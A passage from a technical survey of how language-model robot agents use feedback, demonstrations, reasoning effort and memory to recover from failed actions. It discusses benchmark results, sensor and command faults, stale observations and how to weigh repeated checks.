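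However, a model can memorise a sequence that worked in practice without learning how to plan the next one, as the hallway course without a camera showed. Practice runs also start from the same position every time, while a robot at work has to continue from whatever situation its last attempt left.

In one of the test campaigns in *DynaHarness* (2026), retries continued from the current state. Of 400 simulated episodes, 20.75% succeeded by the benchmark's own test. An AI model then judged the failed attempts and wrongly accepted 11 episodes in one condition and 22 in another, which raised the recorded success rate to 23.5% and 26.25%, respectively, even though the robot's actions had not changed. Measuring how well an agent recovers therefore requires a separate check of the final state, or some of the apparent recoveries will be the evaluator's mistakes.

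RoboICL gives GPT-6 Astra two kinds of experience to draw on, without retraining it. Demonstrations are recordings of someone doing the task correctly. Interaction memory is a record of what the robot itself has done in the current episode. Both use the same format:

1. what the cameras and joint sensors showed before a movement
2. the movement commands
3. a receipt stating how much of the movement the robot carried out
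4. what the cameras and sensors showed afterwards

The receipt lets the model distinguish a bad plan from an interrupted one. In a tower-building run, the model sent 15 small movements, but the controller carried out five and rejected the sixth. After the receipt recorded this, the model commanded smaller rotations and finished the tower.

A complete record of the episode would be too long, so RoboICL keeps a fixed number of entries. One is always the most recent, and the others are spread over the episode. With five entries in a 700-step episode, the model sees what happened around steps 0, 140, 280 and 420 as well as its latest movement, with markers for the gaps. In a test on four tasks, spreading the entries scored 80.25 points, while keeping the opening and most recent movements scored 73.5. The researchers chose their settings on the same tasks, so the advantage may be smaller on others.

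The same four tasks showed that demonstrations can't replace a memory of the current run. The researchers divided 24 entries between the two in different proportions:

| Entries from the demonstration | Entries from the current run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 57.50 |
| 12 | 12 | 80.25 |
| 16 | 8 | 80.00 |
| 22 | 2 | 60.75 |

The robot's own record shows where it has departed from the demonstration of how the task should go. Each score comes from only 20 runs, but the drop at either end of the table is large.

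Liu and colleagues also tested RoboICL on a real robot arm, which had to put a peg in a hole, fold a towel and build a small bridge, with five trials per task. The average progress score rose from 14 points without demonstrations to 63 with one and 79 with three. These scores include partial credit, so they overstate how often the robot finished a task. With three demonstrations, it inserted the peg in two trials and completed the bridge in one.

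The examples did not prepare the robot for every situation. In the other three peg trials, it brought the peg to the hole and then stalled, because the camera images barely changed once the peg touched the surface and gave the model little information for correcting the motion. The robot scored 100 with the towel used in the demonstrations but 40 with a larger one, apparently because it copied the demonstrated motion too closely. In simulation, a demonstration raised the score for building a tower from 16 to 100 but lowered the score for sorting objects from 100 to 71. A builder should therefore test a demonstration before relying on it, even if it shows a perfect run.

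In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose what to keep from the demonstrations and prepared a package of guidance, example motions and reference pictures for each benchmark. During a task, it typically ran a motion from the package and compared the outcome with the pictures. It matched or beat the best published results in most of the 12 settings. The reference pictures may be particularly useful after a failure, because they show the model what the scene should have looked like at that point.

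### Asking a person for help

A robot may need a person for information or physical help. Thea has one tool for asking the user a question and waiting for the answer, and another for sending a message without waiting. In one demonstration, the user asked for a bottle of water, but the robot found only other drinks. It asked which one to bring, and the user chose orange juice. Retrying wouldn't have helped, because the robot couldn't know which drink the user would accept. Thea asks questions only as a last resort, after the model has checked its map of objects and its current view. It can also remember an answer as a standing preference so it doesn't have to ask again.

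Physical help is harder to arrange because the person changes the scene and the model needs information about what changed. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a "help" skill in addition to its usual skills, such as "pick" and "place". After a failure, the model can try again or request help and describe the problem. If it requests help, a remote operator controls the robot through a headset, fixes the problem and reports in ordinary language what happened, for example that the towel is now on the carrier robot. The model uses this report to plan the next step. Without the report, the model might send the arm to look for a towel that is no longer on the floor.

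The researchers tested this with two robots, one with an arm and one that carried a box. The robots had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish from a home-like space, and 12 people took part. The table shows the average number of pieces collected:

| Who was in control | All rubbish | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| The model, with help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
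| The model alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Working alone, the model often got stuck in a loop. It kept searching for an object it couldn't detect, or continued searching without detecting that the robot had dropped what it was holding. This usually happened before the robot delivered anything, so even a successful grasp received no credit. The model was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and current models might well score above zero.

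Help on request clearly beat full autonomy. The difference between help on request and full human control was not statistically significant, but with only 12 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Everyone also drove the robots before trying the help condition, after 30 minutes of practice, and that experience may have improved the help condition's results. With hard items such as crumpled paper, some people typed instructions when they needed to take the controls, and human operating errors led to collisions between the robots.

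Hasegawa and colleagues did not test the operator's help without the report, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from telling the model what had changed. They also did not study what happens when the system misjudges whether an action succeeded. A robot asks for help only if it detects a failure, and their system counted a drive as successful if the software could generate a route. A robot that got stuck along its route would therefore not have asked for help.

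## Whether written reasoning adds anything to feedback

A loop may recover from a failure because of the feedback, the model's written reasoning about it, or a stronger model. Many comparisons change two of these at once. Inner Monologue (2022) isolated the effect of feedback by changing only the reports that a robot arm's planner received. Measuring what written reasoning adds requires a similar experiment that changes only the reasoning and keeps the model and observations the same.

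In 2022, "thought" meant a sentence or two between actions, which the model learned to write from examples in its prompt. The term now also covers the longer reasoning that developers train models to write before they answer. Builders can often use a reasoning budget or an effort level to set how much a model reasons.

### Thoughts in a household game

Yao and colleagues tested thoughts in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads a sentence in reply. There is no camera, and no gripper to slip. Google's PaLM-540B played 134 games of six types, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Its prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of task. For each type the researchers built six prompts, and they changed which thoughts the examples contained:

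| Thoughts in the examples | Average success | Best of six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None ("Act") | – | 45% |
| Restricted, in the style of Inner Monologue | 48% | 53% |
| Free (ReAct) | 57% | 71% |

All three versions read the game's reply after every action, so feedback can't explain the differences. The worst ReAct prompt scored 48%, higher than the best prompt without thoughts. On average, ReAct scored 62% higher in relative terms than acting alone, which puts the average for acting alone at roughly 35%. The benefit was uneven, though, and in games that required two objects, the best scores with and without thoughts were both 41%.

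The Inner Monologue label is a little misleading, because this version received no extra feedback. It could write thoughts that broke down the current goal or named the current subgoal, but not thoughts that judged a subgoal complete, chose the next one or suggested where an object was likely to be. The gap between 53% and 71% therefore measures the value of those missing thoughts. In a robot harness, an evaluator already decides whether a step is complete, so unrestricted thoughts may add less there.

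Changing the model made a difference too. With the same prompts, GPT-3 scored 78.4%, against 70.9% for PaLM.

Thoughts can also mislead the model. In one failed game, a person deleted a false sentence from the model's thoughts and added some hints to a later thought, and the model then completed the task. The thoughts clearly influenced the actions, although the hints also gave the model new information.

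### How much came from the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the written thoughts were responsible for ReAct's performance. They ran ALFWorld with four newer models and rewrote the worked examples in several ways. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games per version of the examples, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

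| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts between actions, as in ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts before the first action | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| A stock phrase in place of each thought | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Two failed commands, no advice on what to do next | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
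| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

The GPT models did better when all the thoughts came before the actions than when they were spread between them. For these models, a stock phrase with no information about the task worked about as well as real thoughts, or better. Changing the type of task in the examples hurt performance far more, even though the types share most of their commands. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed one object being put away and the task required two.

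Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples. That conclusion fits the GPT models better than Claude 3 Opus, which scored highest with the original prompt. Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30% when stock phrases replaced the thoughts, and a drop that large over 60 games is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4's 23.3% is also oddly low, since the older GPT-3 scored 78.4% in the original study. The prompt format may have suited GPT-4 badly, and if so, many changes to it could have helped.

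Every version of the agent still read the game's replies, so the critique isn't evidence against feedback. If anything, one result supports feedback. All three GPT models scored higher when their examples included two invalid commands and the reply "Nothing happens", perhaps because this showed them what a failure looks like.

It is also weak evidence about models trained to reason, since none of the four models had that training. Many current robot harnesses include no worked examples, so the model has no solution to copy. Worked examples can still mislead a model when a harness includes them, as a demonstration did when GPT-6 Astra sorted objects with RoboICL.

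Written reasoning may be more useful as a record than as preparation for the next action. *ReCAP* (2025) has a model break a task into subtasks and return to the larger plan after each one. On a simulated cooking task of 23 to 40 turns, success stayed about the same when the model wrote only its plan and actions, without separate thoughts. Success fell substantially when the harness dropped the record of earlier reasoning as the model returned to the larger plan.

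### Models trained to reason

*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on PARTNR, a benchmark in which two simulated robots share household tasks. In *PARTNR* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, people solved 93% of the tasks and language models without privileged information solved 30%. The 2025 test was much easier for the models because they read text instead of camera images, and a skill such as "pick" worked as long as the robot was close enough to the object.

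The test had four settings, which differed in whether one model planned for both robots and whether the planner knew where every object was. Of the two OpenAI models tested, o3-mini, a reasoning model, completed 86–92% of tasks. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, completed 82–88% and was 1 to 7 percentage points behind in each setting.

Those two models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. DeepSeek-Llama-70B, a Llama model retrained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, allows a somewhat closer comparison. It completed 70–84% of tasks, compared with 82–84% for Llama 3 70B, and did not do better in any setting. Li, Hamilton and colleagues regard DeepSeek-Llama-70B as outdated and unrepresentative of leading reasoning models, but the result still suggests that training a model to write out its reasoning doesn't automatically make it a better robot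 planner.

Models of both kinds misjudged where the robot was. In one run, DeepSeek-Llama-70B reasoned at length but still tried to pick up a sushi mat from too far away. The simulator returned an error saying that the robot wasn't close enough. After this one line of feedback, the model corrected the mistake by sending the robot to the kitchen counter.

Berman and colleagues varied the reasoning budget within each model, which avoided the problem of comparing different models. In July 2026, they ran the eleven navigation tasks with no reasoning, with a budget of 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and with "adaptive" settings in which the model decides how much to reason. On the combined navigation score, which runs from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 with no reasoning, 20,000 tokens and the maximum adaptive setting. Opus 4.7's score varied by no more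 than 4 points.

Mythos Preview was the exception, scoring 40.2 on the low adaptive setting, about 49 with 20,000 tokens and 54.1 on the maximum adaptive setting. The 14-point range may overstate the value of reasoning, because almost every model that had the low adaptive setting scored worst on it. With 100 trials per setting, each score could also have a standard error of up to 5 points.

When newer models wrote programs to control simple systems such as a pendulum, a larger reasoning budget made their results worse, possibly because they overcomplicated the programs. The simulator paused while they worked, so the decline came from worse decisions, not from delay. When models wrote programs to make legged robots balance and walk, only GPT-5.4 gained significantly from more reasoning. On the robot arm, the budget made no major difference to the Claude models, but this is weak evidence about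 direct control because the models so rarely completed those tasks.

Berman and colleagues judged that more reasoning alone was unlikely to overcome the weaknesses of that generation. They attributed the progress between generations to improvements in other abilities, such as vision and understanding of three-dimensional space.

### Results from October and November 2026

Newer models gain more from reasoning. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, tested six models in October on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark family behind the July arm tests. The models chose target positions for the robot's hand, with no demonstrations and no ready-made skills. Each model attempted the same 100 starting scenes at three effort levels:

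| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 38% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gains for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are too large to be due to chance. Taken individually, the gains for Argon and Sol could be due to chance, as could Opus 5's decline, but Argon and Sol both improved at every step. GPT-6 Astra made almost the same number of calls at each level, between 4,773 and 4,936, so its extra reasoning went into individual decisions rather than more attempts.

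At every effort level, the harness required the model to write a sentence or two with each movement, stating what it observed and why it chose that movement. The figures therefore show the effect of more reasoning on top of a short ReAct-style thought. They do not show what the visible thoughts themselves add.

Extra effort helped most on tasks that a model could already do sometimes. On one task that involved putting two named items in a basket, Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 1 in 10 to 8 in 10. But no model at any effort level managed to put two mugs on the correct plates, or a mug on a plate with a pudding to its right, in 180 attempts at each task.

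A model can also describe a problem correctly without being able to solve it. The arm usually stopped short, covering on average about two-thirds of the commanded distance. When a model ended a run, the harness prompted it to note what would have been useful to know at the start. In failed runs, 91% of the notes from Opus 5 mentioned movements that fell short, compared with 16% of those from Gemini 4 Argon, yet Argon succeeded several times as often. The models wrote these notes too late to use them, but the results suggest that how well an agent explains its failures is not a reliable measure of how well it performs.

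*TuringSpace* (November 2026) tests spatial judgement with interactive puzzles on a screen, without a robot. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased the share of puzzles solved from 29.6% to 74.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 67.2% to 83.2% for GPT-6 Astra. However, models that reasoned more did not necessarily solve more puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32% of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra reasoned 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest quarter, whereas the amount of reasoning by Sonnet 5.5 barely varied.

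A builder still has to test effort levels on the robot's own tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) covers eight models on four agent benchmarks. Higher effort often raised overall success, but models also failed some tasks that they had solved with less effort.

### ReAct against a single attempt in a smart home

A ReAct loop may add less to a model that already reasons before it answers. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, compared the loop with single attempts in October, using models from 2024 and 2025. Four of them, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and a Grok 4 model, reason before answering.

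The main test used 250 multi-device requests, some with invalid parts. A second test required responses to 25 failures, such as a power cut, a cloud outage or conflicting sensor readings. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both wrong and missing commands.

| Model | Devices: single attempt | Devices: single, tuned prompt | Devices: ReAct | Failures: single attempt | Failures: ReAct |
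|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Grok 4 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4 | 52.4 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3 | 37.7 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 |

On the device requests, ReAct beat a plain single attempt with only one of the six models, and a single attempt with an automatically tuned prompt beat ReAct with all six. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez recommend single attempts for controlling devices and agents for responding to failures. The evidence for using agents to respond to failures is weak, because ReAct's largest gain on the failure tests was 2.9 points and the margins of error were about 5 to 10 points.

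The device requests came from a benchmark that scored the agent's commands against an answer key, so no real lamp or heater had to respond. The researchers also connected the agent to a live home-automation system with both dummy and real devices, where it switched a smart light on and off, but this was a demonstration without a success rate. Reading results is of little use to a loop when the answer is fixed in advance and no device fails unexpectedly. The comparison also adds thoughts and observations together, so it couldn't have separated their effects even if ReAct had performed better.

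### The same feedback, different models

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the feedback the same and changed the model. In its November simulations, an agent wrote a program for a robot arm, received a report on its performance, and revised the program twice. This loop is slower than ReAct, with one decision per round of trials instead of one per movement. The five tasks included hanging up a tool and plugging in a USB-C connector, and the scores come from scenes the agent had not practised on.

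| Model | First program | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 57% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% |

Four of these configurations started at 43–45% and ended anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the quality of a model's first program was a poor predictor of how well it could use feedback. GPT-6 Astra gained only 5 points here but scored highest when Espinola and colleagues had models move an arm directly, which suggests that a model that is strong in one kind of loop may be weaker in another.

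More reasoning had no consistent effect on Opus 5, which ended at 74% at both low and extra-high effort. The averages also depend heavily on single tasks. At extra-high effort, 20 of the 29 points Opus 5 gained came from plugging in the USB-C connector, where its success rate rose from 0% with its first program to 100% after two revisions.

Chen and colleagues also varied the report while keeping the model the same (Opus 5 at extra-high effort). Overall success was 25% with one report for the whole run and 52% with one for each skill, although the single report did better on packing syringes. The largest difference was in hanging up a wrench, where success was 7% with the single report and 90% with a report for each skill. With the single report, the agent kept rewriting the final reach, because that was where the robot visibly missed. The actual error was in an earlier estimate of the position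 of the wrench's ring, which only the skill-by-skill report included.

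## When observations are wrong or out of date

In the wrench task, the single report misled Opus 5 by leaving something out. Feedback can also be false. In a made-up example, a robot drives to a shelf to fetch a mug, and its gripper closes on air. Any of four faults could be responsible:

| Fault | What went wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | A smear on the lens hid the mug's handle | A second camera |
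| Good image misread | The model took the mug's reflection in a window for the mug | A view from another angle |
| Outdated memory | Someone moved the mug after the robot last saw it | A fresh look before reaching |
| Altered command | The model aimed correctly, but a slipped joint put the hand 4 cm to the left | The hand's position in a camera image |

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for VLAs, sorts faults by where they enter. Some, such as blur or a shifted camera, affect the observation before the model decides. Others, such as execution noise or a dropped command, affect the command after the decision, and a third group changes the scene itself. Misreadings and outdated memories arise inside the agent, even when every sensor and motor works, so better hardware may not fix them.

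### Degraded images

Huang and colleagues also tested how four models cope with changed conditions on RoboColiseum. They took tasks such as picking out a block by colour and changed one condition at a time, keeping the same layouts. The image-quality faults were randomly lost frames from the head and wrist cameras, a partly covered lens, and several kinds of noise. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
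|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Background and lighting | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Camera position | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Image quality | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Robot's starting pose | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Poor images hurt Sol far more than the other models. Sol and Astra have the same average score on the other four changed conditions, so a builder could not have spotted this weakness from the rest of the table. Poor images lowered Opus 5.5's score by 0.20, only slightly more than the 0.18 drop from a reworded instruction.

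Each model ran once per case, and Argon used a lower reasoning setting than the others. A single score covers all the image faults, so it doesn't show whether lost frames, the covered lens or noise made Sol's performance drop sharply. Builders can introduce these faults one at a time to find out which ones affect the model they plan to use.

An old frame, or a frame from the wrong camera, can look normal, unlike a black frame, which shows that something is wrong with the camera. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, tests stale camera frames and also replaces one camera's view with a constant image or a copy of the other camera's view.

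Language models are much better at noticing an explicit error than a plausible wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into software tools and tested six small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials without an injected fault. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result did not improve detection.

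If robot agents behave similarly, the harness should turn silent faults into explicit errors where it can. For example, sensor noise makes it very unlikely that two frames from a real camera will match exactly, so a few lines of code can check for an exact match and return "head camera has not updated" instead of the old picture.

### Clear images, misread

No such check would have caught the error Grok 4.1 Fast made when Berman and colleagues asked it to steer the real Go2 to the table with the blue X. The robot started with its back to the table and happened to be facing a glass door. Grok sent it charging at the table's reflection in the glass, and the researchers had to stop it. The camera had worked correctly, and the image did contain a blue X. An X looks the same in a mirror, so the model didn't have reversed lettering as a clue. Turning the robot around would have shown a second table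 with the same mark.

When the Go2 walked into a small bin, Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the bin but misjudged the bin's position. In another run, the researchers coloured the camera image by estimated distance. The model often discussed the colours and what they meant, but at a corridor turn it steered towards some plants and a water cooler instead of the open space. In both cases the model had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. These runs used models from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, a harness that measures the clearance itself and blocks unsafe movements, as Thea's does, doesn't depend on the model interpreting the image correctly.

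Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, measured how often a model misreads the result of its own action. They used OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model, to solve a mechanical puzzle with a real robot arm. The puzzle had four sliding or turning parts, and some of them blocked others. At each step the model chose a part, the arm tried to move it, and the model judged what had changed. There were ten trials for each kind of observation:

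| What the model received | Steps where it misjudged the result |
|---|---|
| Colour images | 21.7% |
| Colour images with depth | 26.8% |
| The true position of every part, as text | 4.9% |

Every trial with images contained at least one misreading. The errors with text can't have come from a sensor, because the model contradicted the correct description it had just received.

Oddly, o1 solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with each of the three kinds of observation, and it needed fewer steps with colour images than with the true positions. To investigate, Zenkri and Brock ran GPT-4o, another older model, on a simulated version of the puzzle and sometimes told it the opposite of what its action had done. The model succeeded in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate and in about 66% when 40% of them were false.

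The false reports were associated with fewer loops in which the model repeated the same sequence of moves, which may be why they helped. This doesn't justify giving a robot false information, because a wrong move in this puzzle wastes only a step, while a false report about a full glass could lead to a spill. The harness can instead detect repeated sequences and warn the model without corrupting the observations.

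### Commands altered on the way to the motors

Berman and colleagues included a navigation task, drift_detection, in which a simulated Go2 patrols four waypoints in a loop. The test silently alters the model's commands, adding a systematic error to the robot's movements. The error accumulates, so the model has to detect it from the camera and compensate.

Suppose a fault turns a robot 2 degrees to the left for every metre it walks. If its camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a distant doorway shifts by only 21 pixels in the image over the first metre, which a model can easily overlook. After ten metres, the robot faces 20 degrees to the left of its intended direction and is about 1.7 metres to the left of its intended path.

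A model that corrects each error as it appears can keep the robot roughly on course. It could do better by detecting that the errors always go the same way and steering 2 degrees further right for every metre. If the errors were random, with left and right equally likely, five in a row would go the same way only one time in 16. Even a short record of requested and observed movements can therefore help distinguish a steady fault from random error.

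Berman and colleagues report the models' drift_detection results only as part of a combined score for eleven navigation tasks, so readers can't rank the models on that task alone. They also report that a camera view from behind and above tended to help with the task. A compass reading would show a drift in heading directly.

In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested three VLAs trained to follow a person. In simulation, they compared a constant sideways push, like that of a moving floor, with gusts of the same size that varied in direction. At the highest strength, the constant push reduced the three models' successes by 66%, 47% and 59% from their normal levels. The gusts reduced them by only 36%, 19% and 33%, presumably because pushes in different directions partly cancel out.

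The three models also had trouble using evidence of their own movement. After a knock rotated the robot, the researchers could usually read the direction of the rotation from the models' internal activity, but that signal had little effect on which way the robot turned next. A simple script that knew the direction found the lost person more often, using only the turns already available to the robot. If language models have a similar weakness, the harness would help by stating the direction and size of an unexpected movement.

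Some altered commands don't show up in the robot's own measurements. If the base of an arm has slipped relative to its joint sensor, the sensor may report exactly the requested angle while the hand is several centimetres away from its target. A report of requested against measured movement would then show no error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, used a camera to find a fault of this kind on a real arm. Their method, ACTUS, relies on a world model, a network that predicts the next camera observation from recent observations and a command. It works in four steps:

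1. Predict what the camera should show if the robot carried out the command as given.
2. Calculate how that prediction would change if something had rotated or scaled the command.
3. Find the alteration that best explains what the camera actually showed.
4. Once the evidence passes an alarm threshold, apply the opposite alteration to later commands.

This reduced the arm's error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. In a simulated pushing task, it raised the success rate from 65% to 86%.

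A simpler alarm that responds only to the size of the prediction error can miss a fault. If a weak motor makes the arm move less than commanded, there is less movement to predict, so the error may shrink. ACTUS avoids this by looking for the particular changes that an altered command would cause. It doesn't use a language model, but a harness could use the same basic idea by commanding a small test movement and measuring the result with a camera.

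### How far to trust one look

Since any observation may be wrong, a report of success or failure only changes the probability that an action worked. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time. A camera check reports success after 90% of real successes and after 20% of failures. In 100 attempts:

| | Check reports success | Check reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 attempts worked | 72 | 8 |
| 20 attempts failed | 4 | 16 |

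Reports of success are right in 72 of 76 cases (95%), but reports of failure are wrong in 8 of 24 (a third). False reports of failure are this common because the action usually works, so the check has many more successes than failures to misjudge.

Odds make it easier to combine several looks. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (share of successes that give this report ÷ share of failures that give it)

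Before the check, the odds that the action worked are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A report of success multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which gives 18 to 1. A second, independent report of success multiplies them by 4.5 again, giving 81 to 1, or about 99%. A report of failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth.

| Reports | Chance that the action worked |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Success | 95% |
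| Success, then success from an independent look | 99% |
| Success, then success from the same blocked angle | 95% |
| Failure | 33% |
| Failure, then success from an independent look | 69% |
| Failure, then failure from an independent look | 6% |

For the blocked angle, the calculation assumes that the second look repeats the first verdict nine times in ten, because the gripper still hides the same part of the object, and is independent the rest of the time. A second report of success then raises the probability only from 94.7% to 95.1%. Asking the model to judge the same picture again has a similar problem, since anything that misled it the first time is still there.

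The example shows why a robot should usually look again before it retries. If it retried after every report of failure, a third of the retries would repeat a finished action, compared with only 6% if it waited for a second, independent report of failure. In about 10 of the 100 attempts, the first look indicates failure and the second indicates success. The action has then probably worked, but there is still a 31% chance that it failed, so the robot should gather more evidence. An extra look takes time, so an immediate retry may still be better when repeating the action does no harm.

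A second look is close to independent of the first only if something about it changes. A new viewpoint helps when an object or a reflection caused the error. *NavTrust* (March 2026), a benchmark for navigation agents, found that systems with a panoramic view were among the more robust to corrupted images.

A different sensor helps when a camera can't show the relevant property from any angle. *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotic Tasks* (Sun, Jha and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example with GPT-4. A robot had to throw away whichever of two cups was empty, but the agent didn't know what was in them. The solution was to lift the cups and compare their weights with a force sensor.

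An additional sensor can also introduce new errors. When *NavTrust* blacked out the colour camera, two agents that also used depth lost 15% and 0%, while three agents that used only colour images lost between 22% and 27%. But corrupted depth readings often made depth-based agents fail badly by distorting the maps those agents used to find free space. An agent that used depth only to calculate positions, and made its decisions from colour images, largely avoided this. The builder therefore has to decide in advance what the agent should do when two sensors disagree. Stopping to take a third reading is often safer than always letting one sensor overrule the other.

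### Dating what the robot remembers

A robot stores information about much more of a building than it can see at any moment, and some of that information goes out of date. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) separates historical records from estimates of the current state. If someone moves a cup, "the cup was on table 1 at 10:05" remains true, but "the cup is on table 1" becomes false. If the harness stores only the second statement, the model has no indication of how old it is.

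Language models don't reliably notice when information is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in May with 400 text-based scenarios about everyday life. Models often accepted questions that assumed an outdated fact, and they had trouble recognising when one change made related memories invalid.

In Thea, the scene graph holds the robot's current estimates. Wang and colleagues give each object an entry with these details:

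- a reference, such as `cup_2`, that stays the same from turn to turn
- an approximate position and size
- a confidence value
- the time a camera last saw the object
- a link to a stored picture

Entries for drawers and cabinets also record whether they are open and what is inside. The summary that the model reads before every decision includes each object's position, confidence and freshness. Each new summary replaces the previous one, and new camera images and distance readings replace the old ones, so the model doesn't have to work out which version is current. Earlier tool results remain in the context, but the instructions tell the model to treat them as history.

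The model uses a stored position only to drive the robot to roughly the right place, then lines up the gripper using a fresh image, so the robot can still succeed if the stored position is a few centimetres out. The model also treats a missing entry as missing information, not as proof that the object isn't there. In one demonstration, a user asked for a power bank that wasn't in the graph. The robot drove to a cabinet, opened the upper drawer, found nothing, closed it and found the power bank in the lower one.

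Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions are coarse and that the system sometimes fails to match an object with its earlier entry. They did not test Thea without the scene graph, so the graph's contribution to the results is unknown.

A timestamp shows how old a fact is, but not whether it still holds. If people move a cup once an hour on average, at random times, the chance that nobody has moved it after t hours is e^−t. That is 85% after ten minutes and 37% after an hour. A cabinet might stay in place for years. How soon the robot should check a fact again therefore depends on the object, and a single time limit would be too long for cups or too short for cabinets.

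*Ego2World* (2026), a planning benchmark built from cooking videos, uses a simple version of this idea. An object's entry in memory becomes stale when the agent has not observed the object for a set number of steps. The agent then gives the entry lower priority but doesn't delete it. If the agent doesn't find an object where it expected to, it lowers its confidence in the entry, because the object may be somewhere it hasn't looked. The agent also corrects its memory after a failed action. If a command fails because a drawer is closed, for example, the agent changes its record of the drawer from open to closed.

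A robot's own movement can make some facts wrong immediately. After it drives half a metre, "the cup is 60 cm in front of the gripper" is no longer true, though the cup is still on table 2. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which deals with agent memory in general, handles this by recording which facts depend on which others. It labels each fact as current, stale, uncertain, historical or in need of recalculation, and lets the agent assert only the current ones. In the cup example, this method would mark the distance for recalculation when the robot moves and keep the cup's table labelled as current.

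The system that Lima and colleagues built at DFKI puts rules for refreshing observations in the model's instructions. The model must get a description of the current state before it acts and refresh it periodically after actions. It must look at objects again after the robot drives somewhere, and check for free space before putting anything down. The instructions also list past mistakes to avoid, such as placing an object even after recognising that the information was out of date.

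The model did not always follow these rules. In some runs it put an object on a table without checking for free space. In the longest test, it carried a box to table 2, where it had already been collecting objects, and put it down without looking at the table again. The table still had plenty of room, so nothing went wrong. Lima and colleagues suggest requiring the model to look again when a surface is cluttered or a task has run for a long time.

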